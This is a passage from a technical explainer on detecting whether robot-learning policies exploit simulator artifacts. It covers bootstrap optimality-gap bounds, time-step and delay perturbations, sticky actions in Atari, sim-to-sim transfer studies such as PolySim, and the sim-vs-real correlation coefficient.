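With one floor, the matching specialist always wins with a score of 100. With two floors, half of all draws contain one of each type, and the careful policy wins with 80. The other half contain two of the same type, and a specialist wins with 100. The average winning score with two floors is therefore 90, 10 points more than any policy can average over all floors.

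In symbols, let Ĵ(policy) be the average score over n simulators drawn at random. The bias is

E[max Ĵ(policy)] − max E[Ĵ(policy)],

where E is the average over all possible draws and max picks the best policy. It can never be negative. On any given draw, the winner scores at least as much as the truly best policy, and the truly best policy's score, averaged over all draws, is its true score. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected winning score never rises as n grows, so drawing more simulators tends to reduce the bias.

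### Estimating the loss and deciding when to stop

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the *optimality gap*, which is how far a given policy falls short of that best policy. They train new policies on new simulators and let them compete with the one under test:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
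2. Draw a fresh set and train a challenger on it, starting from the candidate. Do this several times, with a new set for each challenger.
3. Run the candidate and each challenger on every simulator in that challenger's set, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Subtract the candidate's score from the challenger's.
4. If a difference is negative, the challenger's training did not go well enough. Look for another challenger that does better on that simulator. If none beats the candidate, record zero.
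5. Average all the differences. Then draw many random samples from the list of differences, with repeats allowed, and average each sample. This procedure, the bootstrap, shows how much the average might vary by chance.
6. For 95% confidence, take the value that only 5% of the bootstrap averages fall below, and subtract it from twice the original average. The result is an upper bound on the gap.
7. Stop if the bound is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, enlarge the sets and train a new candidate.

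For example, if the average difference is 12 points and 5% of the bootstrap averages fall below 9, the bound is 2 × 12 − 9 = 15. A developer willing to lose only 10 points would continue training.

The estimate tends to be too high, because each challenger is compared with the candidate on simulators that only the challenger trained on. For a safety check, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. Muratore and colleagues give the example of a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus, with a spring that must be set so that the passenger flies as low as possible. With 30 random draws, the estimated gap was 4.97 metres and the true gap was 4.23 metres.

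More seriously, the method detects dependence on the particular settings drawn, but not on anything they all share. If every simulator in the range has the same faulty collision code, the candidate and all its challengers can exploit it equally well, and the gap between them may be close to zero. The method also assumes that the range covers the conditions in which the policy will be used, and each round requires training several policies in addition to the candidate.

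Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. The policies trained on randomized simulators mostly worked. A policy trained on a single setting failed in 38 of 40 attempts with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. But another method that randomized the simulator without this stopping rule also mostly worked, so the results are stronger evidence for randomization than for the estimator.

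### Changing the time step and the solver

A *perturbation test* changes one implementation detail without changing the task's specification, then measures the same policy again. The change should be large enough to disrupt the suspected quirk but small enough that the performance of a reference policy, such as a hand-written controller, barely changes.

The physics time step is a good setting to change first. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller step, tighter error tolerances or altered contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that stops working. The tester has to keep the interval between decisions fixed. If each action lasts four physics steps and the tester halves the step, each action must last eight. Otherwise the test also doubles how often the policy acts.

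A sensible test is to halve the time step, then halve it again. In a well-behaved simulation, the results converge as the step shrinks. If a policy scores 92 at the original step, 35 at half and 33 at a quarter, while a hand-written controller stays near 80 throughout, the policy has probably been relying on an error that the coarse step produced. Scores of 92, 90 and 90 would not suggest this. Making the step larger is much less informative because it adds errors that could make any controller fail.

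More iterations bring the contact solver's approximation closer to the exact answer to the problem it is given, but they do not help if that problem is wrong. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 positions with no robot present. At the benchmark's settings, PhysX threw the can out from 91% of these positions, at a typical speed of 8.8 metres per second. When they raised the main iteration count from 10 to 32, PhysX still threw the can out from 90%, and the typical speed nearly doubled to 16.8 metres per second. A policy that exploited these ejections might easily have still worked after the change. A smaller time step could even make the ejections faster, because removing the same overlap in half the time requires twice the speed.

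Limiting how fast the engine can separate two bodies had a much clearer effect. With a limit of 1 metre per second, 65% of the positions still led to an ejection, and with 0.1 metres per second none did. Testers should therefore vary several settings, including at least one that acts directly on the event in the recording.

### Adding delay, noise and repeated actions

The contract sets how much delay and sensor noise to test. The four-legged robot's contract allowed each command up to 20 milliseconds to take effect, but its simulator applied commands instantly. A tester could try delays of 5, 10 and 20 milliseconds. If the policy fails at 5 milliseconds while a reference controller still walks at 20, that suggests the policy depends on the simulator's instant response. Failing at 100 milliseconds would not show this dependence, because the contract rules out that delay and few controllers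 could cope with it.

Muratore and colleagues ran this kind of sweep on their two simulated machines, varying the mass, friction, delay and gear size one at a time. They ran each policy 360 times per setting, using the same starting positions for every policy so that none got an easier start. The policy trained on a single setting kept its score over a narrower range of masses, frictions and delays than the policies trained on randomized settings. Gear size made little difference to any of them. A score that peaks sharply at the exact training value is a sign that the policy depends on that simulator setting.

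Adding noise can also expose inputs that never varied during training. In the faulty version of Ant, 84 entries of the observation were always zero. Setting those entries to small random values within the range of real contact forces would have shown how the untrained weights connected to them affected the robot's movements.

A policy may also depend on the simulator's predictability. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for Atari research, originally started every game in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the danger with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally inserting a random action to look for improvements. It never has to interpret the screen. In earlier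 tests, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Three-quarters of new actions therefore take effect at once, and fewer than 2% wait for three frames or more. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen image:

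| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, 25% repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, 25% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's scores barely changed, so the repeats had not made the games much harder, and the Brute's losses came from its need for a predictable game. However, both algorithms were trained from scratch with the repeats switched on, so the table compares learning methods and does not show what happens to a finished policy. Machado and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that comes closer to a policy test. An agent that had memorized its games did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness, while an agent trained with some randomness scored lower in the predictable games but held up better under randomness.

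The form of the randomness matters as well as the amount. In Q\*bert, one wrong hop can send the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, a player can cancel a move by sending a "do nothing" command before landing, and the cancellation will probably work in time. With a fixed delay, the old command continues regardless, and with random substitute actions, the substitute may be the fatal hop. The tester would then be measuring how dangerous the edge is. For the four-legged robot, repeating a whole command would drop the new one, which the contract forbids. The tester should repeat actions for individual physics steps, so that the new command still takes effect within 20 milliseconds.

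### Replaying actions without observations

A simpler test for memorization is to record the actions from a successful run and replay them without the policy. The tester first replays them from the same start, which should reproduce the run exactly if the simulator is deterministic. This only checks the recording. The tester then replays the same actions from other starting positions that the contract allows. If these replays succeed about as often as the policy does, the task can be done without sensor input, and a high score in this simulator is not evidence that the policy has learned to use its sensors.

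The policy may still be using its sensors, so the tester also has to check this directly, for example by giving it observations recorded in a different run. If its score hardly changes, it is ignoring the observations. The starting positions in the two runs should differ enough to require different actions. In the warehouse, a memorized route would still work if the red crate were moved by a millimetre, but not if it were moved by a metre.

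Random waiting at the start of a game is a weaker version of this test. It has no effect in the road-crossing game Freeway, and Machado and colleagues found that methods like the Brute still do well under it because everything after the wait remains predictable. They also noted that a perfectly timed sequence of actions could trigger a bug in Q\*bert. Chrabaszcz and colleagues began each evaluation with up to 30 idle steps, and their high-scoring network still triggered its bug in 8 of 30 attempts and scored low in the other 22. The average of 263,242 points does not show this split, so a tester should look at the individual scores.

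An unstable score does not prove there is a bug. The same researchers' best network for Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, used a sound strategy of digging a hole and sending the ball through it, but it lost almost at once from some starts.

### Switching off one suspected quirk

When a recording points to a particular quirk, the most informative test is to remove only that quirk, as researchers did with wall sliding in Habitat. If the policy's score then drops sharply and the reference policy's does not, the policy depended on the quirk.

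The edit should be as close to the cause as possible. Zhou and colleagues removed the ejections in two ways. When they corrected the threshold in the collision code, no ejections remained and LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before. When they instead limited the separation speed throughout each run, its success on one basket task fell from 87.5% to 50%. The limit acts on every contact, including those the task needs. A tester who had tried only the limit could have wrongly concluded that the policy relied on ejections.

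Atari games are harder to edit because their source code is not public. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) use a tool called HackAtari to change values in the game's memory as it runs. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so some agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle's position. To expose this shortcut, HackAtari freezes the computer's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes the game no harder, but agents that use the shortcut play worse. Maps of which parts of the screen influence these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggests that the agents are playing as intended.

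Most of the researchers' changes make games easier, so that added difficulty cannot explain a drop in score. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. The researchers asked more than 120 people to practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both it and a variation. People did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the learning algorithms that used ordinary screen images, lost more than half its score in 10.

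This is strong evidence that the agents had not learned the games as people do, but weaker evidence that they depended on artifacts. People have seen stationary cars all their lives, but the agents had never seen one in Freeway, so an agent that fails there may only have met an unfamiliar situation. Moving cars are also part of any reasonable contract for the game. The frozen paddle is more informative because it removes a specific cue that researchers already suspected the agents of relying on.

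For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games as open code, which allows edits that were not feasible before, such as moving the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo. They trained agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases, even when the change only simplified the game or replaced its graphics. The researchers warn that some edits alter the objective or the best strategy, and they label each edit by type so that users can distinguish visual changes from rule changes.

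### When an honest policy fails after a tiny change

Contact can magnify very small differences. When a gripper touches a can near its centre, the direction the can turns depends on which side of the centre was touched. If a difference in position doubles every tenth of a second, a billionth of a metre grows to a millimetre in two seconds. That is enough to ruin a task that needs millimetre accuracy, even if the policy doesn't exploit any quirk of the simulator.

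Zhou and colleagues found while building their replay tool that when they saved the state of PhysX during contact and restored it later, the new run drifted from the original by millimetres to centimetres. They could reproduce a run exactly only by rebuilding the scene, replaying every command from the first physics step, and restoring the changes that the benchmark's own code made between steps.

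The advice to discard recorded behaviours that fail at a smaller time step can mislead, because a recording of motor commands cannot react when the can rolls slightly differently. It may fail where the policy would have corrected its grip. The tester should let the policy choose its actions again in the altered simulator and compare average scores over many runs. Replaying fixed commands is still useful for finding the cause of a single event. SimuGuard keeps a run identical until a tenth of a second before the jolt, then changes the setting, which leaves little time for unrelated differences to grow.

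It also helps to measure how much outcomes vary when the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as moving an object by a billionth of a metre, and repeats the whole evaluation. If this turns a third of the successes into failures and a similar number of failures into successes, the task is chaotic, and the tester can learn little about the effect of any other change from individual runs. If the policy depends on an artifact, removing that artifact turns successes into failures much more often than the reverse.

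## Running the policy in a second simulator

Some quirks remain whatever settings the simulator uses. Raising the solver's iteration count did almost nothing to stop PhysX from throwing the can out of its basket, because the same faulty collision code ran at every setting. Switching to a simulator written by other people replaces most of that code at once. It also gives developers a better measure of progress. *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics*, from Genesis AI, the company behind the Genesis simulator, points out that when developers train and test in the same simulation, a higher score may only mean that the policy fits its physics more closely.

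Running an unchanged policy in another simulator is a *sim-to-sim* swap. If the score drops, the cause may be the policy, the second simulator or the code that connects them. The tester should check the connecting code first, because a mistake there can make any policy fail.

### Matching the two simulators

A policy receives a plain list of numbers and returns another, with no labels or units. Both simulators therefore have to supply the same quantities in the same order and on the same scale. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, a guide to moving policies from the company's older simulator, Isaac Gym, to Isaac Sim, shows how much can differ even between two products of one company:

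| Detail | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, stored as four numbers w, x, y and z | w comes last | w comes first | An upright robot appears to be upside down |
| Joint order | One limb at a time, from the body outwards | All the joints nearest the body, then the next ones out | Commands reach the wrong joints |
| Units of motor stiffness and damping | Per radian | Per degree, in the graphical interface | Joints are 57 times too stiff or too weak |
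| Default angular damping | 0 | 0.05 | Spinning parts slow down in one simulator only |
| Default limit on a body's rotation | 64 radians per second | 100 radians per second | One simulator cuts off faster movements |

The tester has to reorder the joint readings before they reach the policy, then reverse that reordering for the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Copying the task's configuration file is not enough, because the damping and speed limits are in the robot's model file.

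Timing also needs to match between the simulators. Suppose an Isaac Gym task advances in steps of 1/60 of a second, each with two physics steps and one action. Isaac Sim always runs one physics step per simulation step, so it needs a step of 1/120 of a second and one action every two steps. Both simulators then run 120 physics steps and apply 60 actions per second.

Masses, friction, gravity and motor models have to match too, but some settings have no counterpart in the second simulator. RoboVerse's *Support Matrix*, written for software that runs one task in several simulators, leaves a cell empty where a simulator does not support a setting. Testers should keep a list of unmatched settings, since one may explain a later failure.

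### Replaying fixed commands

Once the settings match, the tester sends identical motor commands to both simulators and compares the resulting motion. The tester leaves the policy out of this test because it would react to errors and partly hide them. It is easiest to start with the robot hanging in the air and move one joint at a time. Swapped joints, reversed signs and mismatched units show up immediately, without ground contact complicating the comparison. The tester then repeats the comparison with a short walking sequence.

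A long replay is less useful, because small differences grow after contact. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, built a MuJoCo model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and replayed commands recorded in another simulator. After 24 control steps, about half a second, the model's average error was 0.23, compared with 0.64 for a forecast that repeated the robot's last known state. After 100 steps, the model's error was 1.04, worse than the forecast's 0.69. Even so, a walking policy released by the robot's simulator developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the model, and it followed its speed commands about as closely as in the original recording.

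The first few steps of a replay can also expose errors that are hard to detect later. Singh found that some published evaluation code sent every motor command one step late. Singh noticed that all twelve commands were exactly zero in the row where each episode restarted, and the policy network could not have produced those zeros. Each row must therefore hold the command that led to its own state, but the evaluation code took the command from the row before. The delay raised the measured error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps. From 100 steps on, Singh could no longer distinguish its effect from chance, so a tester who compared only long runs would probably have missed it.

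### Running the policy unchanged

The tester can now run the policy many times in both simulators, from the same starting positions, and calculate the transfer gap. The score should measure what the contract requires. In one of Singh's experiments, two groups of policies that stood still ranked third and fourth out of nine on training reward because they never fell.

Adjusting the second simulator until the policy works can make the result harder to interpret. *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, for example, describes moving a walking policy for the ANYmal-C robot from Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's training software, to MuJoCo. The robot was unstable even with the joint order and timing matched. The researchers raised the motor stiffness from 40 to 100 and smoothed the commands by combining 20% of each new command with 80% of the previous smoothed one. The robot then walked stably for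 25 seconds.

With this smoothing, a new command takes five control steps, or a tenth of a second, to reach about two-thirds of its effect. The successful run therefore tested the policy together with a slow filter and stiffer motors. The policy on its own failed in the second simulator, although the motor model may have caused the failure. Singh took a safer approach for ANYmal D. Isaac Lab simulates that robot's motors with a neural network that was not available for the MuJoCo model, so Singh fitted a simpler motor controller to recorded torques and froze its parameters before running any policy.

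### What still differs after matching

Two engines with identical settings can still compute contact differently. PhysX treats surfaces as hard and solves the contacts one at a time in repeated passes. Adjusting the force at one contact affects the others, so some error may remain when the passes end. MuJoCo solves for all the contact forces together and lets surfaces overlap slightly, pushing them apart with a force that grows as they overlap more. A policy that relies on an immediate push from a hard floor may wobble on a softer one.

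In the ANYmal-C runs, the feet touched the ground at similar times in both simulators, but the peak force on the right front foot was about 400 newtons in Isaac Lab and 275 in MuJoCo. The typical difference in joint angle ranged from 0.07 radians at one hip joint to 0.40 at another, or about 4 to 23 degrees. Because the researchers had also changed the stiffness and filtered the commands, these differences cannot be attributed to the contact solver alone.

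Integrators can give different results even when nothing is in contact. At each step, one common formula moves a body using its speed at the start of the step, and another uses its speed at the end. With gravity at 9.81 metres per second squared and a step of 5 milliseconds, the positions they give for a falling robot differ by 2 centimetres after 0.4 seconds. A jumping robot would therefore land at a slightly different time in each simulator. If the contract allows that difference, a policy that fails because of it fails the test.

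### Fourteen humanoid motions in four simulators

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, ran one of the fullest comparisons of this kind. PolySim is software that connects a training program to several simulators through one interface. They used it to teach a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to copy 14 recorded motions. Training took 10,000 rounds for the easy motions, 15,000 for the medium ones and 20,000 for the hard ones.

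PolySim takes one description of the robot and the scene and translates its friction, contact settings, motor models, gains, gravity, time step and masses into each simulator's own options. It also converts observations and actions to common units. Where solvers or integrators still differ, it records the difference as a fixed property of each simulator. An attempt fails if the average position error across the robot's body ever exceeds half a metre.

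The table gives the success rates of policies trained in a single simulator, with no random variation of physical settings:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Isaac Sim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.036 |
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 1.000 | 0.121 |

Policies had almost perfect success rates in the simulator they were trained in, but their success rates dropped by 28 to 96 percentage points in other simulators. For policies trained in Isaac Gym, the drop was 50 points in MuJoCo and 77 in Genesis.

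The choice of second simulator also changes which policies look best. In MuJoCo, the Isaac Gym policies score 0.500 and the Genesis policies 0.121. In Isaac Sim the order reverses, with 0.721 for Genesis and 0.321 for Isaac Gym. A team that tests in only one extra simulator could therefore pick a policy that does worse than the alternative in a third.

Difficulty alone cannot explain the losses in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, since policies trained in each simulator succeeded there almost every time. The MuJoCo results are harder to interpret because the comparison includes no policy trained there. MuJoCo's version of the task might be harder for every policy, so the transfer gaps may overstate how much the policies relied on their original simulators.

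Average tracking error would have been a misleading measure of success. Policies trained in Isaac Gym strayed from the target positions by an average of 140 millimetres there and succeeded every time. In Genesis, the same policies strayed by only 105 millimetres but failed in 77% of attempts, perhaps because many attempts ended before larger errors could build up. Testers should therefore compare tracking errors only between policies with similar success rates.

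### Two simulators with the same physics engine

A policy can transfer better to a simulator with a different physics engine than to one with the same engine. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, and according to NVIDIA, most of the PhysX settings in a task's configuration file carry over unchanged. Isaac Gym policies still did better in MuJoCo than in Isaac Sim, and Isaac Sim policies did far better in Genesis than in Isaac Gym, though neither MuJoCo nor Genesis uses PhysX.

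The name of the engine is therefore a poor guide to how similar two simulators are. The PhysX releases, the defaults and the code around the engine may all differ. Isaac Gym is now deprecated, according to Isaac Lab's *From IsaacGymEnvs*, so newer versions of Isaac Sim are likely to differ from it even more. Names will become even less informative because Isaac Lab 3.0 separates its programming interface from the physics engine, which lets other engines run behind it. Testers should record the engine, its version and its full settings.

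A mistake in connecting the policy to the second simulator is another possible explanation. Lei and colleagues describe how they matched the simulators, but do not mention replaying fixed commands in both. Policies trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim together succeeded every time in both, which makes a gross error such as swapped joints less likely. This does not rule out such an error, because a policy might learn to recognise each simulator and behave differently in each.

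Switching from Isaac Gym to Isaac Sim can reveal that a policy depends on a default setting. But both simulators use PhysX, so a policy could pass in both and still depend on a PhysX bug they share.

### Training in three simulators at once

PolySim can also train one policy in several simulators in parallel. Policies trained jointly in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 56.4% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in their training. This was 52.8 percentage points more than the Isaac Sim policies, 44.3 more than the Genesis policies and 6.4 more than the Isaac Gym policies. The paper's abstract gives only the gain over the Isaac Sim policies, the weakest of the three, and writes it as "52.8%".

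The 6.4-point gain is small enough to be due to chance. The success rates are all consistent with 140 attempts, ten for each motion. If so, joint training led to 79 successes and training in Isaac Gym alone led to 70. A single motion improving from one success in ten to ten in ten would account for the whole difference.

Whether adding simulators to training helped depended on both the training combination and the test simulator. Policies trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 10.0% of MuJoCo attempts, slightly fewer than the 12.1% for policies trained in Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, which was also new to them, they succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for policies trained in Isaac Sim alone and 4.3% for Genesis alone. Policies trained in Isaac Gym and Genesis succeeded in 82.9% of Isaac Sim attempts, again more than policies trained in either simulator alone.

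Lei and colleagues also compared joint training with the usual practice of varying the physical settings of one simulator. When tested in MuJoCo on a motion called Kobe, policies trained with varied settings in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts, and so did a policy trained jointly in those two simulators. Adding Genesis to the joint training raised success to 100%, but this result comes from a single motion.

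Training in the simulators one after another worked less well. On five motions, adding a third simulator to the sequence reduced success in Isaac Gym and slightly reduced it in Genesis. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, in which later training overwrites what the network learned earlier. Parallel training avoids this and adds little time. A training round took 5.0 seconds with all three simulators, versus 4.7 seconds for Genesis, the slowest of them.

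### Does a mixture have to be closer to reality?

Lei and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why joint training should help. For each simulator i, let Δᵢ be its largest error in predicting the next situation. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn the simulator's prediction into the real distribution of outcomes. Under certain conditions, the simulator's error in any policy's score is at most

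C × Δᵢ, where C = γL/(1 − γ).

Here γ again discounts later steps, and L limits how quickly a policy's expected score changes with the situation. The theorem applies to a mixture that picks one of the simulators at random at each step. If the largest error of some mixture is smaller than that of the best single simulator, that mixture also has a lower upper bound on its score error.

The assumption is less natural than it seems. Suppose a real ball rolls 10 centimetres after a push, while simulator A predicts 8 centimetres and simulator B predicts 12. The average of the two predictions is correct, but an equal mixture of the simulators predicts 8 centimetres half the time and 12 the other half, so it is wrong by 2 centimetres every time.

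Mixing can reduce the largest error when simulators are inaccurate in different places. Suppose A is exact on carpet but 4 centimetres off on tile, and B is the reverse. An equal mixture is off by an average of 2 centimetres on each surface. Its largest error is half that of either simulator, so it meets the theorem's assumption.

Even then, the conclusion may not follow, because lowering the upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. If the score depends only on how far the ball rolls on carpet, A predicts every policy's score perfectly and the mixture does not. To avoid this problem, the proof relies on the assertion that some policy's score error comes close to the bound for the best single simulator, but no such policy exists in this example.

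The theorem also differs from PolySim in practical ways. Choosing the best mixture requires knowledge of the real physics, which the simulators lack. In the theorem, the simulator changes at every step, whereas PolySim runs each attempt in a single simulator. And a simulator that predicts scores accurately does not necessarily train a better policy. The case for joint training therefore depends on the experiments. Jointly trained policies also ran on a physical G1, but Lei and colleagues had also randomized physical settings, and they give no success rates for the robot.

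### Simpler tasks gave mixed results

In an earlier study, *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found some fair transfer between engines. They used existing versions of five common tasks, which ran on the MuJoCo, Bullet or ODE engines or on equations written directly into OpenAI Gym, a library of practice environments. For each combination of task, engine and training algorithm, they trained 100 policies from different random starting points and ran each one 100 times in every version of the task.

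These are some of the average scores for balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole and inverted pendulum) or balancing two linked poles (double pendulum):

| Task and training algorithm | Trained in | Score there | Moved to | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, PPO | ODE | 195 | OpenAI Gym | 118 |
| Cartpole, PPO | OpenAI Gym | 193 | ODE | 76 |
| Cartpole, PPO | Bullet | 195 | OpenAI Gym | 26 |
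| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | 199 | Bullet | 112 |
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | Bullet | 182 | MuJoCo | 2 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | Bullet | 1,141 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | Bullet | 1,855 | MuJoCo | 95 |

Policies often kept more than half their score when they moved from MuJoCo to Bullet, but almost none of it in the other direction. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from, but one of their results with a third algorithm, DDPG, suggests a different explanation. DDPG policies trained on the inverted pendulum in MuJoCo averaged only 17 out of 200 there but 105 in Bullet, close to the 112 that the skilled TD3 policies scored in Bullet. Bullet's version of the task seems to give a fairly high score even to policies that could not balance the pole in MuJoCo, so the 112 is weak evidence that the TD3 policies' skill carried over.

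Other apparent successes have similar problems. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro count the running task Half Cheetah among the tasks that transferred from MuJoCo to Bullet, but the policies averaged about −1,000 or −1,500 in MuJoCo, depending on the algorithm, so they had little skill to transfer. In the Bullet version of Ant, most of the observation is dummy values, so the two versions do not give the policy the same information.

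The ODE-trained cartpole policies scored almost the same in ODE, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, but in OpenAI Gym the standard deviation was 66. Most of the policies reached about 200 there, while others did badly. A training algorithm can have a good average even if some of its policies do badly, so the tester has to run the policy that developers intend to use.

This study looks more encouraging than PolySim partly because balancing a pole requires far less coordination than copying a humanoid jump and involves no contact with the ground. The scoring is also more lenient. A pole that stays up for just over half an attempt earns just over half the points, whereas a humanoid that strays too far for a moment fails the whole attempt.

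Lei and colleagues tried to match their simulators, while Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used versions that already existed. Contact solvers are unlikely to have caused the drop from 182 to 2 on the inverted pendulum, because the task hardly uses them. Unmatched masses, motor strengths or observations are more likely causes, and replaying fixed commands could have revealed them.

### An accurate simulator can still be a bad test

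Singh's audit of a *learned simulator* shows why choosing the second simulator by how accurately it predicts motion can go wrong. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and motor commands. To simulate two seconds of walking, it feeds its own predictions back in 100 times, so a small error at one step can affect all the later ones.

Singh rebuilt a published simulator of ANYmal D using 200 seconds of recorded walking. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators earned between 3.79 and 5.13 points there, while a policy trained in the simulator the original developers released earned only 2.07. In MuJoCo, the policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, but the policy from the released simulator fell in only 10%.

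The recording contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, even for policies that always fell in MuJoCo. The policies had also moved into situations far from anything in the recording, where the simulators' predictions were unreliable. Running the policies in MuJoCo showed that they depended on quirks of the rebuilt simulators, which was not apparent from the training scores.

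In a later experiment, Singh fine-tuned copies of the released simulator on MuJoCo data in small steps, to find out when policies trained in them would stop walking and whether any check could predict it. Singh tested 18 copies by training two or three new policies in each and running them in MuJoCo. Standing still earned a walking score of 0.069, and the developers' own policy scored 0.942. Policies trained in the original released simulator scored about 0.6. Singh counted a copy as failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

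All 18 copies predicted MuJoCo's motion more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 fine-tuning steps were enough to stop a copy from producing walking policies. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error. Only two copies were more accurate than the original 100 steps ahead, and it remains unclear whether error at that range predicts walking.

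This experiment tested whether a simulator could train a good policy. Another of Singh's results applies directly to testing a policy in a second simulator. Singh trained a new simulator on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, and it predicted MuJoCo more accurately than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' walking policy fell in 39% of episodes in the new simulator, compared with none in the released simulator and 1 of 80 in MuJoCo. A tester who had chosen the new simulator for its accuracy would have blamed the policy for falls that the simulator caused.

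Running a trusted policy in each candidate simulator was the best quick check that Singh found. Across the released simulator and its 18 copies, the trusted policy's accuracy in following speed commands correlated with how well newly trained policies walked (rank correlation of about 0.8). However, all 19 simulators came from the same original, so the check may mostly measure how much each copy differs from it. The evidence also covers only one robot and one gait, with no tests on hardware.

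The check also needs to be repeated with a policy that is known to fail. The released simulator kept the trusted policy upright, but when its own policy fell in MuJoCo, it predicted none of the eight falls that Singh examined, even when given the true motion leading up to them. It could therefore pass a policy that falls if it were used as the second simulator.

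## Comparing simulated results with a physical robot

Two simulators can share the same flaw, so comparing them may not reveal it. Many indoor simulators, for example, let a robot that hits a wall slide along it, so a policy that relies on sliding could still score well when moved from one of them to another. A physical robot shares no physics code with any simulator, and the policy will usually have to work on one eventually. But robot trials are slow, and moving to hardware changes many things at once. If the score drops, the tester still has to find the cause another way, such as by switching off one suspected quirk in the simulator.

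### Matching a lab to its simulated copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, developed a procedure for this comparison and applied it to Habitat, an indoor simulator. Their robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot with a camera, had to drive to a point specified by distance and direction and stop within 20 centimetres of it. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop.

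The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab, in three arrangements of increasing difficulty. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the resulting model into Habitat. They gave the simulated robot the same width, height, camera angle and image size as the real one. A shared software layer let them switch the same policy code between the simulator and the real robot by changing one line.

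The researchers also had to measure the robot's position accurately, because the policy uses it and they judged success by it. Estimates from the wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres, twice the margin for success. A laser scanner cut the error to 7 centimetres.

Nine policies each drove five routes three times in each of the three arrangements, with the same starting positions and headings in the lab and in the replica. The 405 robot runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

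A policy's score also depends on which physical robot runs it and what condition that robot is in. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) reports eight deployments of a single Rubik's cube policy on three robot hands with varying wear and calibration. The policy's average ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 successful moves across deployments. Because robots wear out, the order of the trials matters too. To compare policies on a robot hand, Zhang et al. switched policies every five attempts so that each was tested with the hand in a similar condition.

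### The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient

Kadian and colleagues summarise the paired scores with the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient*, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated across policies. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

A value of 1 means that the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. A value near 0 means that simulated scores say almost nothing about which policy does better on the robot. Here is an invented set of five policies:

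| Policy | Simulation | Robot | Simulation minus average | Robot minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −40 | −34 | 1,360 |
| B | 30 | 30 | −20 | −14 | 280 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 20 | 26 | 520 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 640 |

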